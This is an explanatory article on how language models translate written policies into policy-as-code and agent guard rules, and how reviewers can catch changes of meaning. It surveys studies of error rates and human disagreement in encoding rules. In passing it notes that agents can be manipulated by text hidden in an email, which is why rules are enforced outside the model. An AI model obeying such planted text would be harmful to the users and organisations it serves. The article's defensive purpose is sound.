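# Catching changes of meaning when an AI turns written policies into code and agent configuration

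## What happens when an AI turns written rules into something a machine enforces?

Organisations write most of their rules in ordinary language. A shop has a refund policy, a hospital has a rule about who may open a patient's record, and a bank has a procedure for moving money between a customer's accounts. A written policy is a set of such rules, stated by the person or body with authority over them. For a long time, people applied written policies by reading them and using their judgment. Software now applies many of them, but it needs a version with one exact meaning, so somebody has to translate the ordinary language into that version.

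In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) named the two versions of a policy. "Natural language policy" is the human wording, and "digital policy" is the set of access rules that compile directly into something a machine executes. They warned that the human wording may be ambiguous and therefore hard to encode, but said little about the translation itself, which was then done by administrators and programmers.

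Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since taken over part of that job. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026), customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can write a rule in plain language and have it automatically converted into code that controls which tools an AI agent may use. In an AWS guide, a single command turns a one-line description of a refund limit into a policy.

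The AI's code can run without an error and still differ in meaning from what the policy's author intended. This difference is called intent drift, though some writers use the term for a separate problem, in which an agent strays from its goal during a task. Catching it depends on the people who review the translation, and no study seems to have measured how well they do this in a working organisation. The closest evidence comes from people who read formal specifications, review code or translate access rules, and from past failures.

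### From a meaning to a decision

Suppose the head of customer service at a shop knows which refunds should go out. That knowledge is the policy's meaning. The head of service writes a few sentences, which are the written policy, and a language model turns them into code. Each time a refund request arrives, a machine permits or denies it by running the code, without consulting the written policy. If the two disagree, the machine follows the code and doesn't flag the disagreement.

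Policy-as-code means rules written in a language that a machine evaluates to permit or deny requests. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, uses a language called Rego. An example policy in its documentation includes a rule that forbids servers reachable from the internet from using an insecure protocol. In Rego, "reachable from the internet" becomes a series of lookups from the server to its ports, from each port to a network, and from the network to a label that marks it as public. The translator has to get each lookup right. The engine only makes the decision, and other software enforces it; Hu and colleagues call these two parts the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. Cedar, a language from AWS, has a smaller vocabulary. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a Cedar rule either permits or forbids, a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit",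 and the engine denies any request that no rule matches.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools along the way, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund. Agent configuration determines what the agent may do. It includes the agent's instructions, its tool permissions, and its guard functions, which are small programs that inspect an action before it goes ahead. A model can misread its written instructions or be manipulated by text hidden in an email, so several vendors have moved the rules outside the model. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model proposes a tool call and a separate policy engine accepts or rejects it. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a pipeline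 that translates an agent's instructions, tool definitions and policy documents into the policy language Cedar. The newest product of this kind is only days old, and Pogorelec (2026) covered it on 2 December in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. A translated rule is therefore often both policy-as-code and part of an agent's configuration.

A formal specification states, in an exact notation, what a program must do, so that a machine can check the program against it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a range of specifications. The simplest is a test, which pairs one input with its expected output. A contract is a condition that the program checks each time it runs. Heavier specifications use logic, and a prover can check them for every possible input. At the far end are special-purpose languages whose specifications are complete enough for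 a tool to generate the program from them. Policy-as-code is near that end. The engine runs the rule itself, so there is usually no separately written program whose disagreement with the rule could reveal a mistake.

Studies of specifications are relevant to policies because readers have much the same task in both cases: judging whether an exact statement matches a piece of prose. The comparison is imperfect because most of the research Lahiri surveys concerns small self-contained functions, such as one that tidies a list. These functions don't deal with managers or final-sale items, as a policy might.

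### Meaning to text, text to code

Lahiri calls the underlying problem the "intent gap", meaning that a program may not do what the person who asked for it had in mind. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person wants 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, while another wants 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurred twice. The request fits both readings. A human programmer would ask which was meant, or would know from the surrounding work. A model, Lahiri argues, picks the reading that its training data make likely, and typically keeps one copy. The gap has existed as long as programming has, but he thinks AI widens it, because models produce code faster than people can examine it and the code looks right even when it is wrong. The example needs no experiment to support it, but the claim that AI widens the gap is more an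 argument than a measurement, and it comes from a position paper by a researcher who wants investment in the remedy.

When a program is translated from a written policy, the intent gap splits into two. The first gap is between what the policy's author meant and what the text says, because the author left something out or used a word with two senses. The second is between the text and the code, where the sentence was clear enough but the translation departed from it. Faithfulness concerns the second gap. A translated rule is faithful if it means what its source sentence means, so it is judged against that sentence rather than one annotator's model answer.

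Anyone who can read both the sentence and the code can in principle judge whether the code is faithful. That comparison doesn't resolve the meaning-to-text gap, because the sentence itself can leave the intended rule unclear. Suppose a policy allows refunds "within 30 days of delivery, up to $200". The wording doesn't settle whether a customer gets a refund for a parcel that never arrives, or whether a clerk who issues two $150 refunds against the same order has broken the limit. A more capable translator could only make a better guess, or ask.

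*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the meaning of a formula as the set of cases it admits, and the meaning of prose as the set of cases its user intends. In the logic the paper uses, a solver can test whether two formulas admit the same cases, but it can't test a formula against the prose, because only the user knows which cases they intend. Lahiri, approaching the problem from software practice, also concludes that only the user can certify that a specification is right.

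Code has to be precise, so an AI translating a vague policy must choose one meaning, usually without telling anyone. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example. (Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about what an agent has done earlier in a session.) A bank's written policy blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but doesn't say whether refused transfers count towards the total. The generated code counts every attempt, which the AWS scientists call the safer reading for a cap. A policy writer who meant only completed transfers now has a stricter rule than intended, and would find out only by reading the code closely or hearing from a customer. The scientists advise policy writers to state whether they mean the attempt or the outcome, give the time window, and name the account or person that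 a limit applies to. They say that validation can show that the generated policy is well formed, but that judging whether it matches the writer's meaning "stays with the person who owns the document".

### One refund rule and six requests

A small example shows how the differences arise. The written policy reads:

*Support staff may refund an order within 30 days of delivery, up to $200. Larger refunds need a manager's approval. Final-sale items never qualify for a refund.*

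The author means the 30 days to cover every refund, including the large ones. Written out exactly, the author's meaning and a plausible translation look like this:

```
Meant:        permit if  the item is not final-sale
                         and days since delivery <= 30
                         and (amount <= 200 or a manager approved)

Translated:   permit if  (days since order <= 30 and amount < 200)
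                         or a manager approved
```

The translation is short and readable, and like the policy, it includes a time limit, an amount and a manager. Every request in the table below comes from support staff, and no manager has approved it unless the row lists an approval.

| Request | Author's meaning | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50, 7 days after delivery, 12 after ordering | permit | permit | same |
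| $500, 7 days after delivery, 12 after ordering | deny | deny | same |
| Exactly $200, 7 days after delivery, 12 after ordering | permit | deny | wrongly denied |
| $50, 25 days after delivery, 35 after ordering | permit | deny | wrongly denied |
| $50 final-sale item, 7 days after delivery, 12 after ordering | deny | permit | wrongly permitted |
| $500, approved by a manager, 90 days after delivery | deny | permit | wrongly permitted |

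Most people testing the rule would start with a small refund that should pass and a large one that should fail. The translation handles both correctly, as the top two rows show, so these tests would miss all four of its mistakes.

The mistake at exactly $200 comes from using "<" where the policy requires "<=". The same mistake appears in official AWS documentation. The page on Cedar policies lists the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" and, directly below it, gives a policy to enforce it that tests whether the amount is below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote that code.

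Counting from the order date instead of the delivery date does more damage than the table suggests, because the window in the code closes early by however long delivery took. A customer who waits six weeks for a sofa has no window at all. Yet the line "days since order <= 30" looks natural, and many shops do count that way.

The code omits the final-sale rule. A reviewer who checks whether each condition in the code makes sense won't find the omission, because no line deals with that rule. To find it, the reviewer has to start from the policy and look for each sentence's counterpart in the code.

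The author meant approval to be an additional requirement for large refunds. The translation makes it an alternative to the other conditions, so an approved refund skips the time limit and would go through even for a final-sale item. The Dogwood guide has a nearly identical rule, which requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. The code generated for it avoids this problem by forbidding refunds over $500 unless an approval for that charge was recorded in the past 30 minutes. An exception to a "forbid" rule only lifts the prohibition, so another rule must still permit the refund.

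The approved refund at 90 days is also the only row that a reviewer with just the written policy could dispute, because the sentence about larger refunds doesn't repeat the 30-day limit. It counts as an error here because the author's intent is given as part of the example, but in practice someone would have to ask the author.

A structural check would catch none of the four mistakes, because it tests only the form of the code, such as whether it compiles, and not its meaning. In its simplest comparison, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) prompts a model to translate the policy into Rego, deny by default, and preserve the original meaning "as closely as possible". The study counts a policy as correct if it compiles, satisfies a style checker, and passes a positive and a negative test. The refund translation, written in tidy Rego, would meet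 that standard if the positive test were the $50 refund and the negative test were the unapproved $500 one, but it would fail if the negative test were the final-sale item. Such tests catch a mistake in meaning only if someone picks a distinguishing example, a concrete case that two candidate versions of the rule decide differently. Only the bottom four rows are distinguishing examples.

Real traffic may not supply them either. AWS's *start-policy-generation* advises customers to review generated policies and test them in log-only mode, which records the engine's decisions without blocking anything. That is sensible, but the log will reveal the sofa problem only if a customer returns a sofa during the trial and someone reading the log recognises the refusal as wrong.

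### Two directions of error

The errors in the table run in two directions. Let *I* be the set of requests the policy's author means to permit and *T* the set the translation permits. The translation is too permissive if it permits any request outside *I* (*T* \ *I* is non-empty) and too restrictive if it blocks any request in *I* (*I* \ *T* is non-empty). With no intent drift, *T* = *I*. The refund translation is both too permissive and too restrictive, so it can't be ranked as stricter or looser than the policy overall. Many papers use "sound" and "complete" here, but in opposite senses. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits only what the user intends, while Lahiri calls one sound if it rejects nothing valid.

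Readers can easily mistake whether an edit makes a policy stricter or looser. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that is available unless the order includes limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition, so that the exception now applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. This makes the policy looser, though it looks stricter, because the added condition narrows the exception. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which was previously denied the discount, now gets it. Software can determine the effect of such an edit exactly by comparing two Cedar policies, and Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this kind of comparison as a reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for confining agents. But the comparison needs two pieces of code,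 and for a first translation there is only one, because the set *I* is in the author's head.

Errors that make a rule too strict are also more likely to be reported than errors that make it too loose. A customer who is refused a legitimate refund complains, and a support agent passes the complaint on, but a customer who gets money back on a final-sale item has no reason to write in. Strictness is often safer for a single request, but Mondl and colleagues found in field testing that when generated policies were too narrow, the AI agent became much less useful and developers responded by switching the protections off altogether. They give no figures, so it is unclear how common this is.

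### Measuring a reviewer

The obvious safeguard against these errors is to have a person review the translations, and two numbers measure how well that works. The detection rate is the share of translations with a changed meaning that the reviewer marks as wrong. A false alarm is a correct translation that the reviewer (or an automatic check) marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct translations marked this way.

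Many studies instead report overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that were right, which can be badly misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 translations change the meaning. A reviewer who approves everything catches none of them but is right 90 times. A reviewer who rejects 8 of the 10 bad translations and 12 of the 90 good ones is right 86 times, and so ranks lower on accuracy.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If *p* is the share of translations with a changed meaning, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

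accuracy = *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

When *p*, the share of items that are wrong, is small, the detection rate barely affects accuracy. The formula also explains why accuracy in an experiment is a poor guide to accuracy in a workplace. A reviewer who approves everything scores 50% in an experiment where half the items are wrong, and 98% in a workplace where one in fifty is wrong. Detection and false-alarm rates do not automatically change with *p*, although people may well check less carefully when errors are rare.

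Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is especially easy to miss in an accuracy figure. A reviewer who drifts from the second pattern to the first, approving more and more on sight, ends up catching no real errors, yet their accuracy rises by four points.

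## How often does the translation change the meaning?

Published error rates for translated rules run from under 1% to over 80%. Some systems are better than others, but much of the range comes from researchers counting different things as errors. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measure changes of meaning most directly, in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They judged that their system, NGAC-IR, which translates access rules one sentence at a time, got the meaning wrong in 31 of 714 sentences (about 4%). The other systems they tested on the same sentences got it wrong in 10% to 16% of them.

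### Compiling and passing tests

Some published figures come from structural checks alone. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. In that experiment, 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid, but a syntactically valid program can still use the wrong tax rate.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) also tested translated rules in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*. Their pipeline uses a language model to pick out the parts of a rule (who may do what, to which resource, under what conditions) and then write the rule in Rego. They gave it 485 access-control statements. It set aside 96 as not clearly rules, and 371 of the remaining 389 translations compiled (95.3%). The pipeline then wrote tests for each translation, some with a request the rule should permit and some with a request it should deny. The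 code passed 82.2% of the permit tests and 98.9% of the deny tests.

These tests are weak evidence about meaning because they come from the same reading of the sentence as the code. If the model drops "on their own ward" when it takes a sentence apart, the phrase will be missing from both the code and the tests, and the code will still pass. The 98.9% is also easier to reach than it looks, because a policy that refuses everybody passes every test of that kind. When Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy generated the tests by fixed rules instead, the pass rate for requests that should be permitted fell from 82.2% to 62.1% for the same code. They attribute most of these failures to the tests rather than the code, which is plausible, but it means the pass rate depends on the quality of the tests as well as the translations.

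In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, the same two researchers compared a later version of the pipeline with a single plain prompt, using Claude for both. Of 372 statements, the pipeline produced code that passed the study's structural checks and both kinds of test for 50.3%, and the plain prompt did so for 15.3%. Most of the gap comes from refusals, which counted as failures. The pipeline produced code for 206 statements and the plain prompt for only 77. A refusal is inconvenient, but people can see that the rule is missing. On the 77 statements that both attempted, the scores were much closer, at 90.9% for the pipeline and 74.0% for the plain prompt.

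The later pipeline also repairs its own tests. If the generated rule contains a condition that a "should permit" test doesn't satisfy, the pipeline adds the missing value to the test. This stops good code from failing because of an incomplete test, but it would also let through a condition that the model made up. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that they measured "operational validity", not full equivalence to what the policy was meant to do.

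### Meaning the same

*Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) started from policies already in code, so that software could compare each translation with an original. The researchers took 580 policies written in AWS's access-control language, 41 of them from user forums and the rest variations on those. They asked a language model to describe each policy in prose, in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. In a fresh session, the same model wrote the policy again from the description alone. A solver then searched for any request that one version permitted and the other denied. If there was none, the two policies meant the same.

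Most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rebuilt between 86.4% and 93.7% of the policies exactly, but one reasoning model, a Claude model, rebuilt only 36.0%. Models without a reasoning step rebuilt between 15.4% and 45.8%. The wrong versions could still look right. When descriptions of the original and rebuilt policies were compared for text similarity, every reasoning model scored at least 90.7%, including the one that rebuilt 36.0% exactly.

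These figures could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a company translating its own rules. They may be too pessimistic because the experiment had two steps, so the model could make a mistake when it described the policy or when it rebuilt it. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But few written policies are as exact as a description made for rebuilding code, so the figures may instead be too optimistic.

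Habib and colleagues used judgment instead of a solver to check translations. Their system produces policies for Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a US standard that stores a policy as a network of users, resources and permissions. An open language model with 27 billion parameters fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and ordinary software turns the forms into the network. The researchers, with help from a language model, then compared each output with its source sentence. The outputs were shuffled and didn't show which system had produced them. An output counted as an error if, for example, it had the wrong actor, action or object, swapped a permission for a prohibition, missed the main point, or had no basis in the text.

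By this measure of faithfulness, NGAC-IR scored 95.7%. The same language model scored 89.5% when it wrote the rules directly, without the form, and 90.3% when the researchers also told it what kind of rule each sentence contained. Code4Policy, a published method that uses a simpler template, scored 83.9%. NGAC-IR's score fell to 91.7% with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b.

The 95.7% includes 133 sentences with what the researchers call a minor problem, such as a missing detail or a name that is too general. In access control, a name that is too general can give someone too much access. If a sentence lets a clerk see a patient's ID number but the rule uses "patient record", the clerk can read the whole file. Elsewhere in the paper, Habib and colleagues treat this substitution as an error that a check should catch. Only 77.0% of the outputs had no problem, so the share of sentences that kept their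 exact meaning is between 77.0% and 95.7%.

All 714 sentences come from the requirements documents of a health-record system, a university registration system and a conference-management system. Such documents tend to use short, separate statements to say what each user may do. Habib and colleagues note that real policy documents may be longer and less regular, which would probably make them harder to translate. People who had built the system did the marking in a single pass, although hiding the names guards against favouritism.

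### Matching one annotator's rules

Most earlier work on these sentences used a stricter-looking measure called exact match, which counts a translation as correct only if it equals the rules that one annotator wrote. NGAC-IR's outputs are faithful 95.7% of the time, but they match the annotator's rules for only 44.5% of sentences overall, and for between 30% and 64% depending on the document.

Much of the difference comes from harmless choices. For example, if one person names a resource "appointment_detail" and another names it "appointment_details", exact-match scoring counts this as an error. Even careful annotators sometimes disagree about what kind of rule a sentence contains.

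Exact match can also rank systems in the wrong order. On the 54 sentences about conference management, NGAC-IR matched the annotator on only 29.6% but was faithful to all of them. The direct method, when given the kind of rule, matched on 74.1% but was faithful to only 79.6%. Its prompt included examples that followed the annotator's conventions, so it wrote rules in the annotator's style.

Exact-match scoring can also overstate a system's accuracy. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that combines several commercial models. The team reported exact-match scores between 97.3% and 99.6% for it on the same 714 sentences, with seven errors in total. When they later marked its outputs for faithfulness, they found 70 errors, a score of 90.2%. So at least 63 translations that matched the annotator's rules were later marked wrong. Either the annotator's rules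 were also wrong in those cases, or the later marking was stricter about what the sentences required.

High scores may also depend on the wording of the test sentences. Habib and colleagues had a model rephrase about 40 sentences from each of three documents without changing their meaning, and ran both versions through the single-model part of Text2NGAC. On the health-record sentences, exact match dropped from 58.3% to 8.3%. Part of that drop occurred because the system copied the new verb and the annotator had used the old one. When the researchers accepted synonyms, accuracy still fell by 14 to 19 percentage points. They tested the full system only on the conference sentences, where the drop was about 8 points and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An organisation's policies will be worded differently from any public test set, so it shouldn't expect the published scores to hold for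 them.

### What goes wrong

In SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Gupta, who co-wrote the two Rego studies, lists five recurring changes in generated policies but doesn't say how often each occurs. The rules below are invented to illustrate these changes.

| Change | Written rule | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition or scope dropped | Nurses may read the records of patients on their own ward. | Permit any nurse to read any patient's record. |
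| Exception kept, ban lost | Nobody except a manager may refund a final-sale item. | Permit managers to refund final-sale items. (Nothing stops the general refund rule from covering other staff.) |
| Attribute invented | Contractors may not open payroll files. | Forbid access if the user's "employment_type" is "contractor". (The company's system has no such field.) |
| Time limit removed | Auditors may view the accounts during the annual audit. | Permit auditors to view the accounts. |
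| Wrong action | Support staff may not delete customer records. | Forbid support staff from archiving customer records. |

The measured errors give the most evidence for dropped conditions. In *Structured Decomposition*, the model given the plain prompt left out the ownership condition (as in "their own records") in three of five policies that needed one, and a status condition such as "pending" in four of nine. The pipeline, which checks specifically for each kind of condition, left out none. In NGAC-IR, four of the 31 errors involved a dropped condition.

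There is less evidence about lost bans, but it is worrying. Eight of the 77 statements that both methods attempted were prohibitions. The plain prompt produced no working "deny" rule for five of them, and the pipeline failed on one. Typically, the faulty file contained only a default denial. Such a file refuses everyone when tested alone, so it looks correct, but the ban disappears when the file is combined with a rule that grants access.

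*Structured Decomposition* found no invented attributes in the 77 policies from either method. Public test sets may understate this problem, because a model can't guess the field names in a particular company's database.

None of these studies gives a separate rate for time limits, but Habib and colleagues found that limited access can become permanent even when the model translates the sentence correctly. NGAC-IR can record a condition such as "after registration closes", but the engine that enforces the rules can't check it. The ordinary export therefore turns the condition into a comment and grants the permission at all times. This affected 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%), while the model lost a condition in only four sentences. The researchers recommend a stricter export that leaves out conditional permissions so that another program can check them.

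Text2NGAC reports a case where the system got the action wrong. One sentence in the health-record document has staff enter a patient's ID number "and then enter or edit demographic information". The system attached "edit" to the ID number and gave staff permission to change it. That rule looks ordinary by itself, but it contradicts another sentence that forbids changing the ID number, and the contradiction exposed the error.

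Gupta's list doesn't include the largest group of NGAC-IR's errors. In 18 of the 31, a permission or duty disappeared because the translation recorded only that one thing was part of another. For example, if a sentence says that a member of staff "is presented with" a list of conflicting appointments, and the translation records only that the list belongs to the system, nobody has permission to see the list. Another seven errors gave a duty the wrong trigger, so the system would act at the wrong time.

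Four of Gupta's five changes usually make a policy too permissive, whereas a missing permission makes it too restrictive. The target language probably explains part of this difference. NGAC can record that one thing belongs to another, and a model can mistakenly record a permission that way. Rego has no direct equivalent. To learn which mistakes to look for, an organisation would therefore do best to study errors in the language it uses. The documents matter too. Only 23 of the 725 access rules in the Text2NGAC collection were prohibitions, so these error counts are a poor guide to policies made up mostly of prohibitions.

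### Statutes and benefit rules

Governments have the same problem with longer and more complicated texts. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments that Kennan, Garcia Guevara and Goodman ran at Georgetown University's Beeck Center between June 2024 and February 2025. The experiments used the eligibility rules for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and Medicaid, which covers health care for people on low incomes. They ranged from asking chatbots about a policy to generating code with the help of retrieved documents. According to Digital Government Hub's published summary, which covers seven states, models did better when the logic was simple and the prompt detailed. The summary gives no error rates, and the models tested are now more than two years old.

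Models have improved a great deal since then. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models performed much better when they had to translate both a tax statute and the facts of a case, with no expert translation to copy.

It is hard to say how good models have become at turning rules into code, because their measured accuracy depends on what their programs are compared with. In the newest study in this area, *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026), four models wrote programs that decide whether a Korean company legally counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date. Bae compared the programs with a version of the rule he had written himself and with 10,901 statements about company status from the annual reports of 1,677 listed companies. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed,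 its programs agreed with Bae's version in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%.

Bae's own version agreed with the companies in 89.1% of cases, so the model had reproduced his reading of the law almost perfectly, including where that reading departed from practice. Some of the remaining 11% has causes other than misread law. His version leaves out a test of whether a company is independent of larger groups, and about a third of the disagreements he sampled pointed to that omission. Companies can also misstate their own status. Still, a researcher who compared the programs only with his own version would have concluded that the translation was nearly flawless.

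Bae's percentages are of cases, while those of Habib and colleagues are of sentences, and the two can differ widely. A badly wrong rule may still give the right result in most cases, because most cases are easy. Bae applied the revenue ceilings introduced in 2025 to companies' figures from 2015 to 2023, when different ceilings were in force, and only 3.5% of the decisions about company size changed. Even when Gemini was given no legal text, its programs agreed with his version in 93.9% of cases.

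One program gave correct results by applying the wrong provision. It was written from the current law alone, which lacked a temporary clause that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. The program instead applied a three-year grace period, which happened to give those companies the same result in their reports up to 2017. Tests on those years would not have revealed the error, but from 2018 the two provisions could give different results.

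*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares translations only with each other. Nine models wrote formal versions of ten provisions of EU law, and a solver searched for cases where two versions gave different results. Even versions with closely matching structures gave different results in many cases. The method can't produce an error rate because it doesn't establish which version is right. But when two versions give opposite results for the same case, at least one doesn't match what the legislator meant.

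### From one rule to a whole policy

A policy usually contains many rules, and mistranslating just one may be enough to cause harm. If each rule is translated faithfully with probability *q* and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* rules in a policy are translated faithfully is *q*ⁿ. For 20 rules at NGAC-IR's rate, this is 0.957²⁰, or about 42%.

| Faithful per rule | 5 rules | 20 rules | 50 rules |
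|---|---|---|---|
| 95.7% (NGAC-IR) | 80% | 42% | 11% |
| 90.2% (Text2NGAC) | 60% | 13% | under 1% |
| 83.9% (Code4Policy) | 42% | 3% | under 1% |

By the stricter count, 77.0% of translations have no problems. At that rate, only about one in 190 policies with 20 rules would be free of problems.

However, errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Policy writers reuse phrases, so a model that misreads "is presented with" once will probably misread it again. More than half of NGAC-IR's 31 errors were of one kind. A single document of 351 sentences accounted for 23 of the 31, while the conference document had none.

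Clustering changes how many policies contain an error, but not the average number of errors per policy. At an error rate of 4.3% per rule, a 20-rule policy contains 0.86 wrong rules on average. If errors were spread so evenly that no policy had more than one, 14% of policies would be error-free. If they were concentrated in as few policies as possible, 95.7% would be error-free and every rule in the rest would be wrong. The true share of error-free policies must lie between these extremes. Because errors tend to cluster, it is probably above the 42% expected if errors were independent, though these studies don't show by how much.

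The calculation also assumes that a policy is translated correctly whenever each of its rules is. Habib and colleagues judged every sentence separately, so their figures leave out mistakes in how rules fit together. The misplaced "or" in the shop's refund code, which let a manager's approval override the time limit, was such a mistake.

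## When is a difference an error, and when is it an interpretation?

The misplaced "or" in the refund code counted as a mistake because the example included the author's intended meaning. In practice, a reviewer usually has only the written policy and the code. If they seem to differ, the translator may have made an error, or may have read an unclear sentence differently from the reviewer. Competent people who translate the same rule separately often write different programs, so a reviewer's own reading is a weak standard.

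### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks like one of the easiest rules to automate. Four US academics, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, asked 52 programmers to do it independently. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the experiment. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. They received speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and the speed limits for the route, and wrote programs to issue mock tickets. One group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Other students worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and received a spoken briefing to clarify it.

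The drive lasted about an hour. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that some programs issued no tickets, while another issued a ticket for every reading above the limit.

Suppose a car records its speed once a second in a 65 mph zone. The driver drives at 67 mph for five minutes, slows to 64 for ten seconds, and then drives at 72 for five minutes.

| Programmer's choice | Tickets |
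|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit is an offence | 600 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit is an offence | 2 |
| Stretches less than a minute apart are one offence | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 5 mph over is an offence | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 10 mph over is an offence | 0 |

The top three choices all fit a law that forbids driving faster than the limit. The other two depart from the law's wording but are closer to how police enforce it, since most officers ignore the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit. Hills are also a practical reason to allow some tolerance, because in the experiment they pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set to it.

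When an officer with a speed gun took one reading and wrote one ticket, lawmakers didn't have to decide whether ten minutes of speeding was one offence or several. The question arose only when a machine began recording speed continuously. Similarly, a company's refund limit written for clerks who handle one request at a time may not make clear how it applies to an agent that can issue fifty refunds in a minute.

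Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the event where Hartzog and Conti presented the work, adds that the results were a warning against leaving such choices to outside contractors, because small details changed the outcome so much that someone with rule-making authority needed to decide them. The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. One said she would if she could build in an exception for herself, and the rest said no.

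These were students without legal training, and no AI took part, so the spread doesn't predict how much AI translations will vary. But the nine models that translated EU law for Vernie and Grabmair also disagreed with each other in many cases.

### Legal training doesn't remove the differences

In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into Turnip, a language that can mark an action as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, including the one for research or study. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of key terms, then worked alone on three other sections.

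The researchers compared the translations two at a time:

similarity = items that both people wrote ÷ average number of items per person.

If one person wrote 40 terms and another wrote 60, and 10 were identical, the similarity between their lists would be 10/50, or 20%. Witt and colleagues calculated this for the terms and for the rules built from them. They then tidied the names, tenses and rule layouts, and calculated it again.

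| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, tidied | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, tidied | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Much of the disagreement over terms was only about form. Tidying raised the similarity of the week-one terms from 4.3% to 39.6% without anyone reconsidering what the Act meant. The meeting probably helped too, but the two weeks covered different sections, so it is unclear how much. The participants had also drafted key terms together, which made a rise in shared terms almost certain. After both the meeting and the tidying, the rules were still only 38.7% similar.

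Some of the remaining differences would rarely matter. One participant used a single term for "research or study", while another used two. Witt and colleagues prefer two because an Australian court has considered the purposes separately. But since the exception covers both purposes, the two versions give the same result unless another rule treats research and study differently.

Other differences have no effect until more rules are added. One section gives copyright owners a rental right over certain works "other than a computer program". One participant wrote a rule that grants the right if the work isn't a computer program. Another granted the right generally and added an exception that denies it for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both valid, but if another rule granted the same right over a computer program, the second version would block it and the first would not.

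The participants also differed on a point where one reading has stronger legal support. The Act lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether copying for research or study is fair. Two participants encoded these as obligations, and the third didn't. Australian courts read "shall" as mandatory, so the third version is probably wrong. Only one of the three published rules mentions how much of the work someone copied. Unless the other two participants covered this elsewhere, they left out a condition, which is an error under any theory of interpretation.

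Agreement procedures can therefore remove distracting differences and make the real ones easier to find, but they can't establish that the agreed version is right. Three people can share a misreading, just as Gemini shared Bae's reading of Korean company law even where that reading departed from practice. Witt and colleagues also warn that tidying a rule to fit the programming language can accidentally change its meaning.

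### Errors that their makers didn't see

Some departures from a rule are plainly errors, but the people who make them may not notice. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a website that predicts whether bankruptcy would cancel a person's debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. All 15 teams finished within the five hours allowed.

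The passage covers debts from fraud, domestic support such as child support, and student loans. Courts agree that each debt needs separate treatment, so a parent who owes child support may still get relief on a student loan. When Escher and colleagues tested the tools on invented debtors with several debts, only two of the 15 gave correct and complete advice, one from a mixed team and the other from a pair of computer scientists. Some of the faulty tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support. Others treated enrolling in school as a way to escape fraud debts.

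The participants did not recognise the errors in their tools. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put their tool on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks record its output as the official outcome of a case. Four of the six law students accepted the website use, but none accepted the court use.

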